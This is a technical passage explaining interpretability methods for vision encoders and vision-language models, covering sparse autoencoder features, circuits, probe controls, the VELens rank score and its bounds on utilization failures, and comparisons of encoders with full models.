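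Position detectors respond to a place in the image, whatever it shows. The researchers found them automatically, by measuring how much a feature's activity depends on position. If $r$ is the overall fraction of patches at which a feature is active, and $r_t$ the fraction at position $t$, the score over $T$ positions is

$$I = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[r_t\log\frac{r_t}{r} + (1-r_t)\log\frac{1-r_t}{1-r}\right]$$

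A feature that is active half the time at every position scores 0. One that is always active in the top half of the image and never in the bottom half scores $\log 2$, or about 0.69. Kim and colleagues counted anything above 0.05 as a position detector. In early layers, these detectors responded to single rows, columns or patches, while deeper ones covered vaguer regions, probably because attention had mixed information between positions. Together, the detectors covered the whole image, so the encoder can represent, for instance, that the traffic light is on the left.

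### From features to circuits

A list of features doesn't explain how one layer's features produce the next layer's. Kim and colleagues connected them in what they call a residual replacement model. It represents the state at each layer by its features plus an error term for whatever the autoencoder missed, and links each feature to those in the next layer. The strength of the link from feature $u$ to feature $d$ is

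$$I(u \to d) = \frac{\partial m}{\partial d}\,\frac{\partial d}{\partial u}\,(u - u')$$

Here $m$ is the score of the class in question minus the average score of all classes, and $u'$ is the median activation of $u$. The product estimates how much $m$ would change if $u$ were reset to its median, counting only the effect that passes through $d$. To build a circuit, the researchers started with the few most important features in the last layer, added the features in the previous layer with the strongest links to those, and repeated this back to the first layer.

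In the circuit for a photograph of a Granny Smith apple, features for the color green dominated layers 0 to 5. Features for round shapes appeared at layer 6 and for round fruits at layer 8. At layer 9, a feature specific to Granny Smiths combined color and shape. In a circuit for a street sign, the printed characters activated features for stripes at layer 0, diagonal lines at layer 1, curves at layer 2, and letters and digits from layer 3. These later fed into a signboard feature, which combined with features for signal lights to give the prediction "traffic light".

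The same method can trace a single feature instead of a class. The detector for upper halves of curves at layer 3 drew on simpler curve and line detectors, and those drew on color contrasts at layer 0. Researchers had found nearly the same sequence in a convolutional network. The feature for the left side of an object drew on position detectors, but also on the error term at layer 2, so the labeled features don't account for part of that computation.

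To evaluate the circuits, Kim and colleagues measured how much of the class score remained when they kept only the features in the circuit. They averaged this over a range of circuit sizes for 1,500 photographs:

| Circuit built from | ViT | DINOv2 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random features | 30.2% | 27.5% | 27.0% |
| Selected neurons | 61.4% | 42.8% | 32.4% |
| Selected features | 94.1% | 85.1% | 82.3% |

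These percentages are averages that include circuits much larger than the diagrams people read, up to the complete set of features. They don't apply to the diagrams themselves, which have only three features per layer.

Small circuits can still be useful. The ViT's circuit for "freight car" included a graffiti feature, because freight cars in ImageNet often have graffiti on them. For each of seven classes, the team used a single image to find one misleading feature, then removed it. The model's score for distinguishing real class members from images with only the misleading cue rose from 0.854 to 0.904 (1 is perfect), while its overall accuracy hardly changed (0.849 to 0.848). A method that analyzes every training image in each class reached 0.917 on the same score.

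However, the circuits don't show where in the image a feature was active, which seriously limits their use for diagnosing a wrong color. To keep the circuits small, the researchers averaged each feature's activation over all patches, so a red car and a red traffic light contribute to the same "red" node. Checking whether the encoder registered the traffic light's color requires looking at the activations at the light's own patches.

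### Why some features have no good label

Early features can look meaningless because they depend on how the image is divided into patches. The corner detector at layer 0 activates only when an L-shaped corner lines up with the patch grid, not when the same corner is split across several patches. A shift of a few pixels can therefore stop the feature from activating and make the photograph look like a counterexample to the feature's label. This matters for small objects like the traffic light, whose edges may fall anywhere on the grid.

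The abstract features of the middle layers can be hard to name concisely, even when a person sees the pattern in the images. Kim and colleagues found that the images and patches that activated such a feature most strongly often conveyed it better than a sentence could.

Automatic labeling doesn't solve the problem of hard-to-interpret features. Many tools use CLIP to compare the images that activate a feature most strongly with a fixed vocabulary, so they can return only concepts that are on the list and that CLIP represents. Given a feature for vanishing points, such a tool might return "railway" or "corridor", which would fit most of the images but not describe what the feature detects.

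A feature's name can be accurate without showing how much of the image the feature depends on. In *Beyond Semantics*, Ro, Choi and Kim (2026) point out that a "dog" feature might combine evidence from the whole animal or respond mainly to a patch of fur. They call the extent of this dependence the feature's information scope.

### Features that depend on the whole image

To measure scope, Ro and colleagues cut two overlapping crops from the same photograph, shifted by one patch horizontally and vertically. For a model with a 24 × 24 grid, the crops share 23 × 23 patches with identical pixels. Only the patches' positions in the grid and the strip of image around the edge differ. A feature that depends on local content should activate on the same patches in both crops, while one that depends on the wider context may activate on different ones.

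For each feature, the researchers turned its activations in the shared area into two maps, $M_1$ and $M_2$, each scaled to sum to 1. They then computed the earth mover's distance (EMD), which is the average distance that activation has to move to turn one map into the other. Their contextual dependency score averages this over the five photographs that activate the feature most, and divides by the diagonal of the shared area, $D$:

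$$\text{CDS} = \frac{1}{5D}\sum_{n=1}^{5}\text{EMD}\big(M_1^{(n)}, M_2^{(n)}\big)$$

In CLIP-L/14-336px, the highest-resolution CLIP model tested, the diagonal is about 32.5 patch widths, so a feature with a score of 0.017 moved by only about half a patch on average, while another, with a score of 0.32, moved by more than 10. The photographs that activated the second feature also had less in common, which helps explain why such features are hard to label.

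Most features in the three CLIP models had low scores, but 15–32% fell into a separate group with high scores. The high-scoring features activated mainly at outlier tokens, a small number of patches with unusually long vectors. In CLIP-B/16, their average activation was 83.5 at outlier tokens and 1.7 elsewhere.

The two groups also carried different information. Ro and colleagues subtracted each group's contribution from CLIP's patch vectors and trained linear probes on what was left. Removing the low-scoring (local) features lowered CLIP-B/16's score for labeling the regions of an image from 25.9 to 11.7, while removing the high-scoring features left it at 26.0. Removing the local features also lowered accuracy at naming the main object in the two lower-resolution models, but raised it from 80.7% to 82.9% in CLIP-L/14-336px. The researchers interpret this as evidence that the remaining features,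 mostly whole-image ones, were very informative about the object. But what was left also included everything the autoencoder failed to reconstruct, which may have helped the probe.

A low score also doesn't prove that a feature uses only local evidence. The score measures whether a feature stays on the same content when the crop shifts, which is related to, but distinct from, how much of the image it uses. A forehead feature, for example, may need the whole animal to distinguish a forehead from other fur, but will still stay on the forehead. The main results cover only the encoder's final layer, so they don't show at what depth whole-image features first appear.

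### Active and steerable features in CLIP

The number of features active at one position varies with the kind of token. Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, trained autoencoders on every layer of CLIP-B/32. In the autoencoders trained with a sparsity penalty instead of a fixed number of active features ($k$), they found 300 to 700 active features at a typical patch, compared with 20 to 50 at a typical token in GPT-2. In all layers, patches near the center of the image had more active features than those at the edges. The class token started with few active features and gained many more around layers 6 and 7.

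Joseph and colleagues suggest that central patches carry more information, which is plausible because photographers tend to center their subjects. The comparison with GPT-2 is weaker evidence about the models, since the count also depends on how strongly training penalizes activity.

They also tested whether single features could control CLIP's output. They set a feature to a very high value at all patches and recorded how the probabilities $P$ of about 5,000 words changed. For a set of images $\mathcal{I}$, a feature's steerability is the sum of squared changes, averaged over images:

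$$S = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{I}|}\sum_{i\in\mathcal{I}}\sum_{w}\big(\tilde{P}_{i,w} - P_{i,w}\big)^2$$

If a feature spreads all the probability evenly over $n$ words that had almost none before, each word adds about $1/n^2$ to $S$, so $S$ is about $1/n$. The researchers' threshold of 0.10 therefore corresponds to spreading the probability evenly over about ten words. In layer 11, 1,322 of the 12,000 features they tested (11%) passed the threshold. About 100 of these moved nearly all the probability to one word, such as "dragon".

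According to the paper's summary, 10–15% of neurons and features are steerable. The main text gives this range for CLIP's deeper layers. The proportions are similar for neurons and features, but an autoencoder has many times more features than the model has neurons. In a sample of a quarter of the features and a quarter of the neurons from layer 11, steering the features could promote about 550 of the words, while steering the neurons could promote only about 50.

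The other 85–90% may still be meaningful. Joseph and colleagues note that a feature may work only in combination with others, or that their vocabulary may have no word for it. Extreme activations may also push the model into states it never normally reaches. A layer's features can be useful even when they are hard to interpret. Suppressing unwanted features, such as those for text written on an image, worked best in CLIP's middle layers, although Kim and colleagues found middle-layer features the hardest to interpret.

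### Features in the decoder's visual tokens

Features can also show how similarly a vision-language model's decoder treats images and text. In *Line of Sight*, Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on layers 8, 12, 16, 20 and 24 of the decoder in LLaVA-NeXT-7B. Each autoencoder learned about 32,000 features from a mix of text and visual tokens from 1.2 million captioned images. Expert raters separately described the images and the text that activated a feature most strongly, and the feature counted as multimodal if the two descriptions matched. The shares of multimodal features and multimodal neurons both grew with depth.

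Rajaram and colleagues found that their autoencoder features were only slightly easier to interpret than neurons, and concluded that neurons in this model already describe images quite well. Kim and colleagues found a much larger advantage in encoders. The two studies used different models, raters and autoencoders, and Rajaram and colleagues rated far fewer features, so the reason for the difference isn't clear.

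Some features had obvious effects on the output. When the researchers activated a water feature at every visual token of a photograph of a cannon on dry land, the model described a moat. They also computed the difference between the average states for two kinds of object and added it to the visual tokens, which made the model describe the second kind instead of the first. A combination of 20 features worked about as well as the full difference.

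Directions taken from text, by contrast, steered the descriptions no better than a random direction did. This was true of both the difference between two object names' unembedding vectors and the difference between the names' hidden states. So even where the logit lens gives "red" at a visual token, adding the unembedding direction for "red" to that token may not make the model treat the patch as red.

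### Sink, dead and alive visual tokens

Looking for features at a visual token makes sense only if the token contains information about the image. Fan and colleagues used the embedding lens and measurements of similarity between tokens, mostly in LLaVA-1.5, and found three groups of visual tokens. About 60% are "alive" and carry information specific to the image. The other 40% are "sink" or "dead" tokens, the ones that read as punctuation or partial syllables.

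Sink tokens are nearly the same in every image. Some are outlier tokens from CLIP with very long vectors, and others attract a lot of attention inside the decoder but carry little meaning. Removing both kinds left LLaVA-1.5-7B's average benchmark score essentially unchanged (52.8, compared with 52.7). Dead tokens attract little attention and hardly change from layer to layer in the decoder. They become a distinct group only around layer 21 of CLIP's 24, so their patches may have contained useful features earlier in the encoder.

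Alive tokens can hold several facts at once. Fan and colleagues made 70 test images in which an object or some text fitted inside a single patch. For five of the six objects the model named correctly, it also gave the right color and number. But color accuracy dropped sharply when the object and its background had different colors, and the model's wrong answers tended to be the background's color.

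These results conflict with Ro and colleagues' assumption that outlier tokens summarize the whole image. Fan and colleagues averaged the CLIP sinks within each of 1,000 photographs and found that the averages had a cosine similarity above 0.99. They concluded that these tokens are mostly redundant. However, two long vectors can point in almost the same direction and still differ in a small component that identifies the image. And removing the sinks will do no harm if LLaVA can get the same information from other tokens. Fan and colleagues therefore have good evidence that LLaVA doesn't need these tokens, but weaker evidence that the tokens contain nothing about the image.

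### Whether features belong to the model or the autoencoder

An autoencoder will produce a list of features for any set of vectors, so the list alone doesn't show that the model uses those features. Some evidence suggests that it often does. Color, line and curve features appear in models trained in different ways, and similar curve circuits appear in convolutional networks. In the Granny Smith circuit, Kim and colleagues found that for every layer, the feature with the most similar direction in the next layer was also part of the circuit, although a separate autoencoder had found it. Rajaram and colleagues' steering directions are perhaps the best evidence, because they came from simple averages, without an autoencoder. Fewer than 100 autoencoder features approximated them well, while random directions needed more.

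Researchers' choices strongly affect what an autoencoder finds. The average number of active features per token was 5 in Rajaram and colleagues' autoencoders and 30 in Ro and colleagues', compared with the 300 to 700 per patch that Joseph and colleagues found. The researchers' settings account for at least part of this range, though the models and layers also differ. Rajaram and colleagues balanced text and images in their training data, citing evidence that features depend heavily on the dataset. Kim and colleagues acknowledge similar concerns, citing a paper by Paulo and Belrose whose title states that autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features.

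Rajaram and colleagues also tested the features by replacing the visual tokens' states with the autoencoder's reconstructions, and LLaVA-NeXT lost only a little accuracy on question-answering tests. When they replaced the states at all positions, accuracy fell almost to chance and the answers became incoherent, so the features left out something the model needed to answer. They attribute the drop to the training data, which consisted mostly of captions and not multiple-choice questions.

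The broad pattern across depth is more reliable than any single feature, because it appears in three encoders and doesn't depend on exactly how an autoencoder divides up a layer. Retraining the autoencoder with a different random seed would be an easy way to check whether an individual feature, such as one for red lamps, reappears. If no such feature appears, the state may still encode the color, either in the part the autoencoder failed to reconstruct or as a combination of other features.

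## Testing whether the evidence for the right answer was encoded

Zhou (2026), in *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence*, looked for a sparse-autoencoder feature in Qwen2.5-VL-7B that showed whether a construction worker was near an excavator or far from it. The best feature was barely more accurate than chance. A probe that combined all the numbers in the same layer's states did much better, so the layer encoded the distance.

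Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, calls the basic idea of a probe simple. It is harder to ensure that a probe succeeds because the model encoded the property and fails only when the model didn't.

### One classifier per layer

For the traffic light, the procedure is as follows:

1. Choose a fact with a definite answer, such as whether the light is red or green.
2. Collect labeled photographs of both kinds, with enough variety that nothing else in the scene gives the color away.
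3. Run the model on each photograph and, at every layer, average the visual tokens that cover the light into one vector.
4. Train a separate classifier for each layer on some of the photographs.
5. Test the classifiers on the remaining photographs and plot the results by layer.

The classifier is usually a logistic regression. For the averaged vector $\bar h_l$ at layer $l$, it estimates the probability of "red" as

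$$\hat p_l = \sigma(w_l^\top \bar h_l + c_l)$$

where the weights $w_l$ and the constant $c_l$ come from training, and $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1.

Zhou followed this procedure with 355 construction scenes. Each scene had two versions, with the same worker pasted either near the excavator or far from it. Every image had the same prompt, which asked whether the worker was in danger, so the wording couldn't reveal the label. Zhou averaged the states over all token positions and trained one probe for each of the 32 encoder layers, the connector and the 28 decoder layers.

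The results use AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen near image gets a higher score than a randomly chosen far one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1. The probe's AUC rose slowly to about 0.70 in the encoder, reached 0.82 at decoder layer 21, and then declined. The model's own answer scores had an AUC of only 0.68, so the model encoded more about the distance than it used. The gap was larger in InternVL3.5-8B, with 0.91 for the probe and 0.63 for the answers.

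These averages include the prompt's tokens, so they don't show whether the information was still at the visual tokens or had already moved to the text. Distinguishing these cases requires separate probes for the visual and text positions.

### Controls for a probe

The most common control is to shuffle the labels and train the probe again. If it still does well on held-out images, something is wrong with the test. *To See or To Please* (2026) ran this control on three vision-language models, and accuracy didn't exceed 53% at any layer, while probes on the same states distinguished real images from blank or noisy ones almost perfectly. *Mechanisms of Non-Monotonic Scaling in Vision Transformers* (2025) reported 0.02–0.20% accuracy with shuffled labels for 1,000 classes, where chance is 0.1%.

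The baseline isn't always close to zero or 50%. In *Response Wide Shut?* (2025), probes on LLaVA-NeXT with shuffled labels scored about 5% on dog breeds and 25% on spatial arrangements, presumably because the spatial task has far fewer possible answers. Unequal classes also raise the baseline. If 69% of the lights in a test set are red, a probe that always returns "red" is right 69% of the time.

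Shuffling labels image by image is a fairly weak control, because random labels contain no pattern that could carry over to new images. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed a stricter control for text. It gave each word a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared, so a probe could succeed by memorizing words. On ELMo, an older language model, a linear probe identified parts of speech with 97.2% accuracy and learned the random labels with 71.2%. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%. The network was barely better at the real task but much better at memorizing, which is a good reason to prefer linear probes.

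The same test also affects comparisons between layers. A probe on ELMo's first layer identified parts of speech more accurately than a probe on its second by 0.6 percentage points, but the second layer had the larger gap in accuracy between real and random labels (31.4 points against 26.0). A small difference between two layers may therefore show only that one layer makes memorization easier. For pictures, one could give each type of object a random label, so that all cars get "A" and all lamps get "B". A probe that learns these labels easily might also learn to answer "red" for fire engines from the type of object, without reading any color.

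An untrained network with random weights is another control. Random weights can preserve information about the pixels, so a probe may detect a large patch of red from such a network's activations. If the probe does as well there as on the trained model, its success shows that color information survived but doesn't show that training put it in a form later layers can use. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that probes learned Hewitt and Liang's random labels much less well from an untrained language model than from a trained one. Success on random labels therefore depends on the representations as well as the probe, so it makes sense to run both controls.

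Related images must all go in either the training set or the test set. If two crops of one photograph are divided between the sets, the probe can recognize the scene and repeat its label. Zhou kept both versions of each scene together. Because the two versions always had opposite labels, separating them could have lowered the score, which would also have distorted the result. Choosing the best layer requires images outside the test set too, because the highest of 61 scores is likely to be partly luck.

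### When a probe picks up the wrong cue

A probe that passes these controls may still rely on something that tends to accompany the fact. On a standard traffic light, for example, the red lamp is at the top, so a probe could learn the position of the lit lamp and never use its color. Recoloring the lamp without moving it would reveal this.

Words can also provide such a cue. Liao, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Decodable Is Not Grounded*, asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B where one object was relative to another, and trained probes at the position where the model decides its answer. A probe distinguished "above" from "below" with 94.1% accuracy, but the model answered correctly only 58.5% of the time. Strengthening the corresponding direction in the model's states raised its accuracy to 79%. The model appeared to have encoded visual information that it did not use.

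The researchers then replaced each picture with a plain gray one. Accuracy stayed about the same, at 59.6%, and strengthening the direction helped almost as much (19 percentage points, compared with 21). Using an unrelated photograph instead also made little difference. But on left-right questions, the gray image reduced accuracy from 82.4% to 49.4%, so the test can detect when answers depend on the picture.

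Liao and colleagues conclude that the probe had read a built-in preference for "above". That can't be the whole explanation, because a preference that is the same for every question can't help a probe tell the questions apart. The names of the objects could help, since lamps are usually above tables. The gray-image results show that the model's answers didn't depend on the picture, but not that the probe's signal came from the words. Running the probe on states recorded with the gray image would test this directly, and if it still scores about 94%, the picture contributed nothing to its accuracy.

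Reading the image tokens avoids this problem in models that place the image before the question, because causal masking prevents those tokens from attending to the question. In Liao and colleagues' study, probes on averaged image tokens scored only 59–67%.

### When a probe misses evidence

The evidence may be encoded even if a probe fails to find it. A linear probe finds only what a weighted sum can separate, and averaging over patches can obscure small objects. If a traffic light covers 4 of 576 patches, an average over the whole image gives those patches less than 1% of the weight.

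A probe may also fail on images unlike its training data. When Zhou applied the distance probe to 140 unedited photographs, its AUC fell to 0.52, while probes for the worker and the excavator still detected them in at least 96% of the photographs. The distance probe had learned from scenes with one pasted worker, so it may not have generalized to real ones. But Qwen's answers were barely better, with an AUC of 0.56, so the model may not have encoded the relation in these photographs. We can't tell from the probe's failure which explanation is right.

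Both kinds of mistake matter when we use probes to classify errors. Zhou examined 263 cases in which Qwen wrongly reported a hazard in the edited scenes. In 154 of them (59%), the probes correctly detected both objects and the distance. However, the distance probe was right only about 75% of the time when near and far images counted equally, so it was probably right by luck in some of these cases. To estimate utilization failures from such a count, we need to allow for the probe's mistakes.

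### The VELens rank score

In October 2026, Veikherman and colleagues published VELens (Visual Evidence Lens), a method for testing whether a model encoded the evidence for the right answer. It applies the logit lens to the visual tokens and checks whether the correct word ranks above its competitors, rather than looking at the top words.

Let $\mathcal{T}^+$ be the set of tokens for the correct word and $\mathcal{T}^-$ the set for its competitors. The best rank of any correct token at visual token $i$ after layer $l$ is $r_l(i)$, where rank 1 is the highest. The score is the fraction of competing tokens that rank lower:

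$$s_l(i) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{T}^-|}\sum_{u\in\mathcal{T}^-}\mathbb{1}\{\text{rank}_l(i,u) > r_l(i)\}$$

The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 when the condition in braces is true and 0 otherwise. If the traffic light is red, the competitors are the ten other colors on the list of permitted answers. Each color has four forms, with and without a capital letter and a leading space, so "red" has 40 competing tokens.

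Suppose, for simplicity, that each color has only one form. At a patch in the middle of the lamp, "orange" ranks 700th in the vocabulary, "red" ranks 900th, and the other nine colors rank lower. "Red" outranks nine of the ten other colors, so the score is 0.9, even though a list of the top five words would include no colors. If the lamp covers four patches with scores of 0.9, 1.0, 0.7 and 0.6, the average for this layer is 0.8.

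Repeating this at every layer gives a list of scores, the layer vector:

$$\mathbf{S} = (S_1, S_2, \ldots, S_L)$$

A decoder with 32 layers reduces the evidence for "red" to 32 numbers, while an ordinary probe on a single layer uses thousands. A logistic regression then uses the 32 numbers to classify the evidence as present or absent.

### The attribute and object probes

VELens needs two such decisions, one for the attribute and one for the object.

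The attribute probe is trained on human annotations of which colors, materials and shapes an object does or doesn't have. It averages the scores of the patches inside the object's marked region. It scores each color separately, so it can find evidence for both "red" and "green" in the same object.

The object probe compares the object's name, as the correct word, with every other word in the vocabulary. It learns to distinguish patches inside the region from patches outside it, using the median score instead of the average. The composite probe detects evidence for the answer only if both probes are positive.

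Veikherman and colleagues compared the rank score with three alternatives. One was an ordinary linear classifier trained on the hidden states. Another, the confidence method, took the highest probability that the logit lens gave the correct word at any layer. The last measured how strongly the word in the question attended to the object's region. These are the AUCs, with LLaVA-1.6-7B first and Qwen2.5-VL-7B second:

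| Method | Color | Material | Shape | Object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank score | 0.97 / 0.94 | 0.97 / 0.94 | 0.91 / 0.87 | 0.90 / 0.81 |
| Linear classifier | 0.93 / 0.92 | 0.94 / 0.94 | 0.83 / 0.86 | not tested |
| Lens confidence | 0.79 / 0.78 | 0.83 / 0.82 | 0.64 / 0.67 | 0.53 / 0.58 |
| Attention | 0.83 / 0.82 | 0.78 / 0.77 | 0.69 / 0.73 | 1.00 / 0.96 |

The rank score was clearly better than the linear classifier in LLaVA, but only slightly better in Qwen. It also worked well with a few dozen labeled examples per class, as expected of a probe with so few inputs. A version that shared one probe across all colors could detect a color missing from its training data, which an ordinary classifier can't do because it needs training on each color.

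Shape was the hardest attribute for the rank score. The researchers suggest that a small patch of a red wooden table can reveal its color and material, but not whether the table is round.

Attention detected objects best, and combining it with the rank score for attributes gave the highest overall AUCs, 0.95 for LLaVA and 0.91 for Qwen. This combination slightly changes what the test measures, because attention shows whether the decoder attends to the traffic light when it processes those words, not whether the visual tokens encode one. If the decoder attended to the wrong place, an attention-based probe might indicate that the evidence was missing even though the visual tokens encoded it.

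### Why ranks work when the top words are unreadable

The logit lens made only about a quarter of visual tokens readable in Krojer and colleagues' comparison, so it may seem strange that the same lens could support such an accurate probe. One reason is that comparing two words removes whatever affects both of them equally. If $w_{\text{red}}$ and $w_{\text{green}}$ are the words' unembedding vectors, "red" ranks above "green" at state $h$ exactly when

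$$h\cdot(w_{\text{red}} - w_{\text{green}}) > 0$$

A component that pushes commas or word fragments to the top does not affect this comparison if it changes the scores of "red" and "green" by the same amount. In the earlier three-number example, the top word at layer 10 was the meaningless "ish", but "red" still scored higher than "green".

The inequality is in effect a linear probe that distinguishes red from green without labeled examples. VELens adds a small amount of training, so it can give little weight to layers where the lens is unreliable. Averaging over patches and combining layers also let many weak signals add up.

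However, some words may rank too high whatever the patch shows. If "white" usually outranks "red", a low score for "red" is weak evidence that the color wasn't encoded. A separate probe for each color can learn its own threshold, which may be why separate probes did better than a shared one (0.97 against 0.91 for materials in LLaVA).

The confidence method's poor results support this explanation, since it used the same lens on the same object regions. But the method also ignored competing words and kept only one layer's value, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from using ranks.

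### Bounding the share of utilization failures

The simplest estimate of the share of utilization failures is the fraction of wrong answers for which the probe detects evidence for the right one. Veikherman and colleagues add bounds that allow for the probe's mistakes. They make two altered copies of each picture without changing the correct answer. One adds noise over the object to weaken the evidence, and the other blurs everything else to emphasize the object.

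Let $\mu$ be the true share of errors that are utilization failures. Let $d$ be the share of errors for which the probe detects evidence in the original picture, $d_-$ the share after adding noise, and $d_+$ the share after emphasis. The theorem is

$$1-\frac{1-d}{1-d_-}\;\le\;\mu\;\le\;\frac{d}{d_+}$$

Suppose a model makes 100 errors. The probe detects evidence for the right answer in 80 of the original pictures, in 40 after noise is added, and in 90 after the evidence is emphasized. It therefore finds no evidence in 20 of the original pictures and 60 of the noisy ones. The share of errors in which the evidence was encoded is then at least 1 − 20/60 = 67% and at most 80/90 = 89%.

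The lower bound comes from splitting the errors without detected evidence into two groups. Some of them do have evidence that the probe missed, and the others really lack it. If $q$ is the fraction of truly missing cases in which the probe correctly finds nothing, then

$$1-d \;\ge\; q\,(1-\mu)$$

because the right-hand side leaves out the first group. Nobody can measure $q$, so the theorem assumes that it is at least $1-d_-$, the fraction of noisy pictures in which the probe finds nothing. Replacing $q$ with this smaller number and rearranging gives the lower bound. The upper bound works the same way. If $p$ is the fraction of cases with real evidence in which the probe detects it, then $d \ge p\,\mu$, and the theorem assumes that $p$ is at least $d_+$.

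Both assumptions are based on the idea that altering a picture does not reliably add or remove evidence. Some noisy pictures still contain evidence, so the probe should detect evidence less often when there is none than when the picture is noisy.

### What happens if the assumption fails

Either assumption could be wrong. Suppose the probe sometimes infers "red" from the position of the lit lamp. In a clean picture, the probe can then falsely detect the color from this cue even if the model failed to encode the color. Noise over the lamp hides both the position and the color, so the probe may make false detections less often in noisy pictures than in clean ones whose color the model failed to encode.

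In the invented example, suppose that 50 errors are utilization failures and the probe detects evidence in all of them. The other 50 lack evidence, but the probe falsely detects it in 30. The total is still 80 detections, so the theorem still gives a lower bound of 67%, although the true share of utilization failures is 50%. The bound is wrong because the probe correctly detects no evidence in only 20 of the 50 errors that lack it, so $q$ is 40%, less than the 60% that the theorem assumes.

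The upper bound can also fail, because emphasis makes evidence easier to detect. Suppose all 100 errors are utilization failures and the probe detects evidence in 80 of them. If emphasis raises the number of detections to 90, the theorem gives an upper bound of 89%, but the true share is 100%.

The bounds also don't account for sampling uncertainty. With only 100 errors, $d$ and $d_-$ could easily be several percentage points off, so a small study would need confidence intervals.

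### Results for LLaVA and Qwen

Veikherman and colleagues tested 6,074 images from Visual Attributes in the Wild, a collection of photographs with more than 17 objects per image on average. They removed ambiguous cases, such as a question about "the car" in an image with a red car and a blue one. The questions covered 11 colors, 15 materials and 5 shapes.

| Model | Estimated share of utilization failures | Lower bound |
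|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 84.4% | 77.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 70.0% | 61.0% |

The pattern was similar for all three attributes. The upper bounds were less informative because emphasizing the object hardly changed the probe's results. In LLaVA, detection after emphasis was 88.8%, which puts the upper bound at about 95%.

The probe detected evidence less often as noise increased, as it should. From 0% to 90% noise, the share of LLaVA's original errors with detected evidence fell from 86.5% to 10.4%, while the model's overall error rate rose from 39.2% to 74.7%. For the bounds, the researchers used 30% noise, which weakened the evidence but left the object recognizable. Stronger noise would have raised the lower bound but would also have hidden the correct answer.

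We calculate from the published figures that LLaVA's lower bound holds if the probe falsely detects evidence in no more than about 31% of the errors that lack it. For Qwen, the limit is about 23%. If the false-detection rate were higher, the published bounds might be too high. But utilization failures would still be the majority unless the rate exceeded 69% for LLaVA or 40% for Qwen, so the main conclusion is quite safe for LLaVA and somewhat less so for Qwen.

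These rates are for the model's errors, where the probe may be less accurate than on ordinary images. The high AUCs come from a test set that wasn't limited to errors, so they don't rule out frequent false detections among the errors.

Some of the labels are also questionable. To get a short list of answers, the researchers merged "octagonal" and "diamond shaped" into "triangular", and "beige" into "white". A model that answered "brown" for a beige wall would be marked wrong, but its error might have little to do with either kind of failure. It isn't clear whether such cases raise or lower the estimates.

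### No common layer for the evidence

The researchers also trained a separate probe on each layer's score. Evidence generally became easier to detect in the upper layers, but the pattern depended on the model and the attribute. In Qwen, evidence for materials was easy to detect from the early layers, while evidence for colors and objects rose sharply near the end. In LLaVA, evidence for objects increased more gradually.

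The information may have been present in Qwen before the late rise, as with the object names that became readable again in Qwen3-VL-8B. Later layers may have moved it between patches or put it in a form that the logit lens could read. The layer where VELens first detects "red" therefore doesn't reliably show where the model first encoded it, and no single layer is the right place to test every model and attribute.

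### Testing the diagnosis by boosting attention

Directing more attention to the evidence should correct some answers if it is present but unused, and should help much less if it is absent. To test this, Veikherman and colleagues added 2 to the match scores between every question token and the visual tokens in the object's region, at every layer. This multiplies the weight of those visual tokens by about 7.4 before the softmax rescales all the weights.

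The change corrected 25.2% of the errors with detected evidence and 12% of those without. It also turned 4.7% of correct answers into wrong ones. The researchers chose the strength of the change to keep this figure below 5%.

The difference between 25.2% and 12% is the best evidence that VELens separates errors usefully, because it comes from the model's behavior rather than from another probe. The corrections in the second group may be cases where VELens missed the evidence, or where a changed answer happened to be right.

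However, the test doesn't confirm the 84.4% figure, because about three-quarters of the errors with detected evidence remained wrong. Some of these may have been false detections, but the boost was also crude. It can't help if the decoder already attends to the right patches and another signal, such as the language prior, overrides the evidence in them.

### Which questions VELens covers

The published results cover two models of about 7 billion parameters and questions about the color, material or shape of one object. Charts, diagrams and 3D scenes need separate tests. Veikherman and colleagues expect the method to extend to yes-or-no questions such as "Is the car yellow?", which need evidence for the same object and attribute as "What color is the car?" They also suggest using the method with scores from the whole picture to check whether an object is present.

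For other questions, evidence for separate words isn't enough. Finding evidence for "cat" and "dog" doesn't show that the model encoded which one is on the left, and finding evidence for "car" doesn't show that it counted the cars. If a question asks which company made a car, a wrong answer could also come from missing knowledge, which is neither of the two failures.

VELens also requires the object's region in the image to be marked. The dataset's annotations provide this, but an ordinary photograph has none. To diagnose the traffic light error, someone would have to outline the light by hand or with an object detector, and keep other red objects out of the outline.

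## Which tasks fail in the vision encoder and which fail later

*Hidden in plain sight* (Fu, Bonnen and colleagues, 2025) tested vision encoders both alone and inside full vision-language models. On all six tasks, the encoder alone did better than the model built around it. This fits Veikherman and colleagues' finding that most errors about color, material and shape are utilization failures. For some other tasks, the evidence is weaker or points partly to the encoder.

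### Encoders that outperform the full model

The six tasks require little knowledge beyond what the pictures show. In three of them, the model must match a dot on one picture to one of four lettered dots on another. The matching point may be the same part of a different animal, the same spot in a scene under different lighting, or a part with the same function, such as a handle. In the other three, the model must identify which of two objects is closer, which of two paintings is closer in style to a third, or which of three or four pictures shows a different object.

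To test an encoder on matching, Fu and colleagues compared the vector $e_{\text{ref}}$ of the patch at the reference dot with the vectors at the four lettered dots, and chose the most similar:

$$\hat{k} = \arg\max_{k\in\{A,B,C,D\}}\cos(e_{\text{ref}}, e_k)$$

This readout needs no training. Only the depth task needed a trained component. The full models combined each encoder with the language model Vicuna and left the encoder's weights unchanged, so both tests used the same image vectors. These are the percentages correct, with DINOv2 first and CLIP second:

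| Task | Encoder alone | Full model | Full model, blank image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same part, different object | 53.6 / 38.4 | 22.5 / 29.7 | 29.8 / 29.8 |
| Same spot, same scene | 81.9 / 53.2 | 17.0 / 18.1 | 25.1 / 24.5 |
| Part with the same function | 41.1 / 29.5 | 15.5 / 17.1 | 15.4 / 14.9 |
| Closer object | 88.7 / 85.2 | 65.3 / 62.3 | 59.7 / 61.8 |
| Art style | 67.5 / 76.1 | 53.0 / 53.8 | 44.6 / 43.9 |
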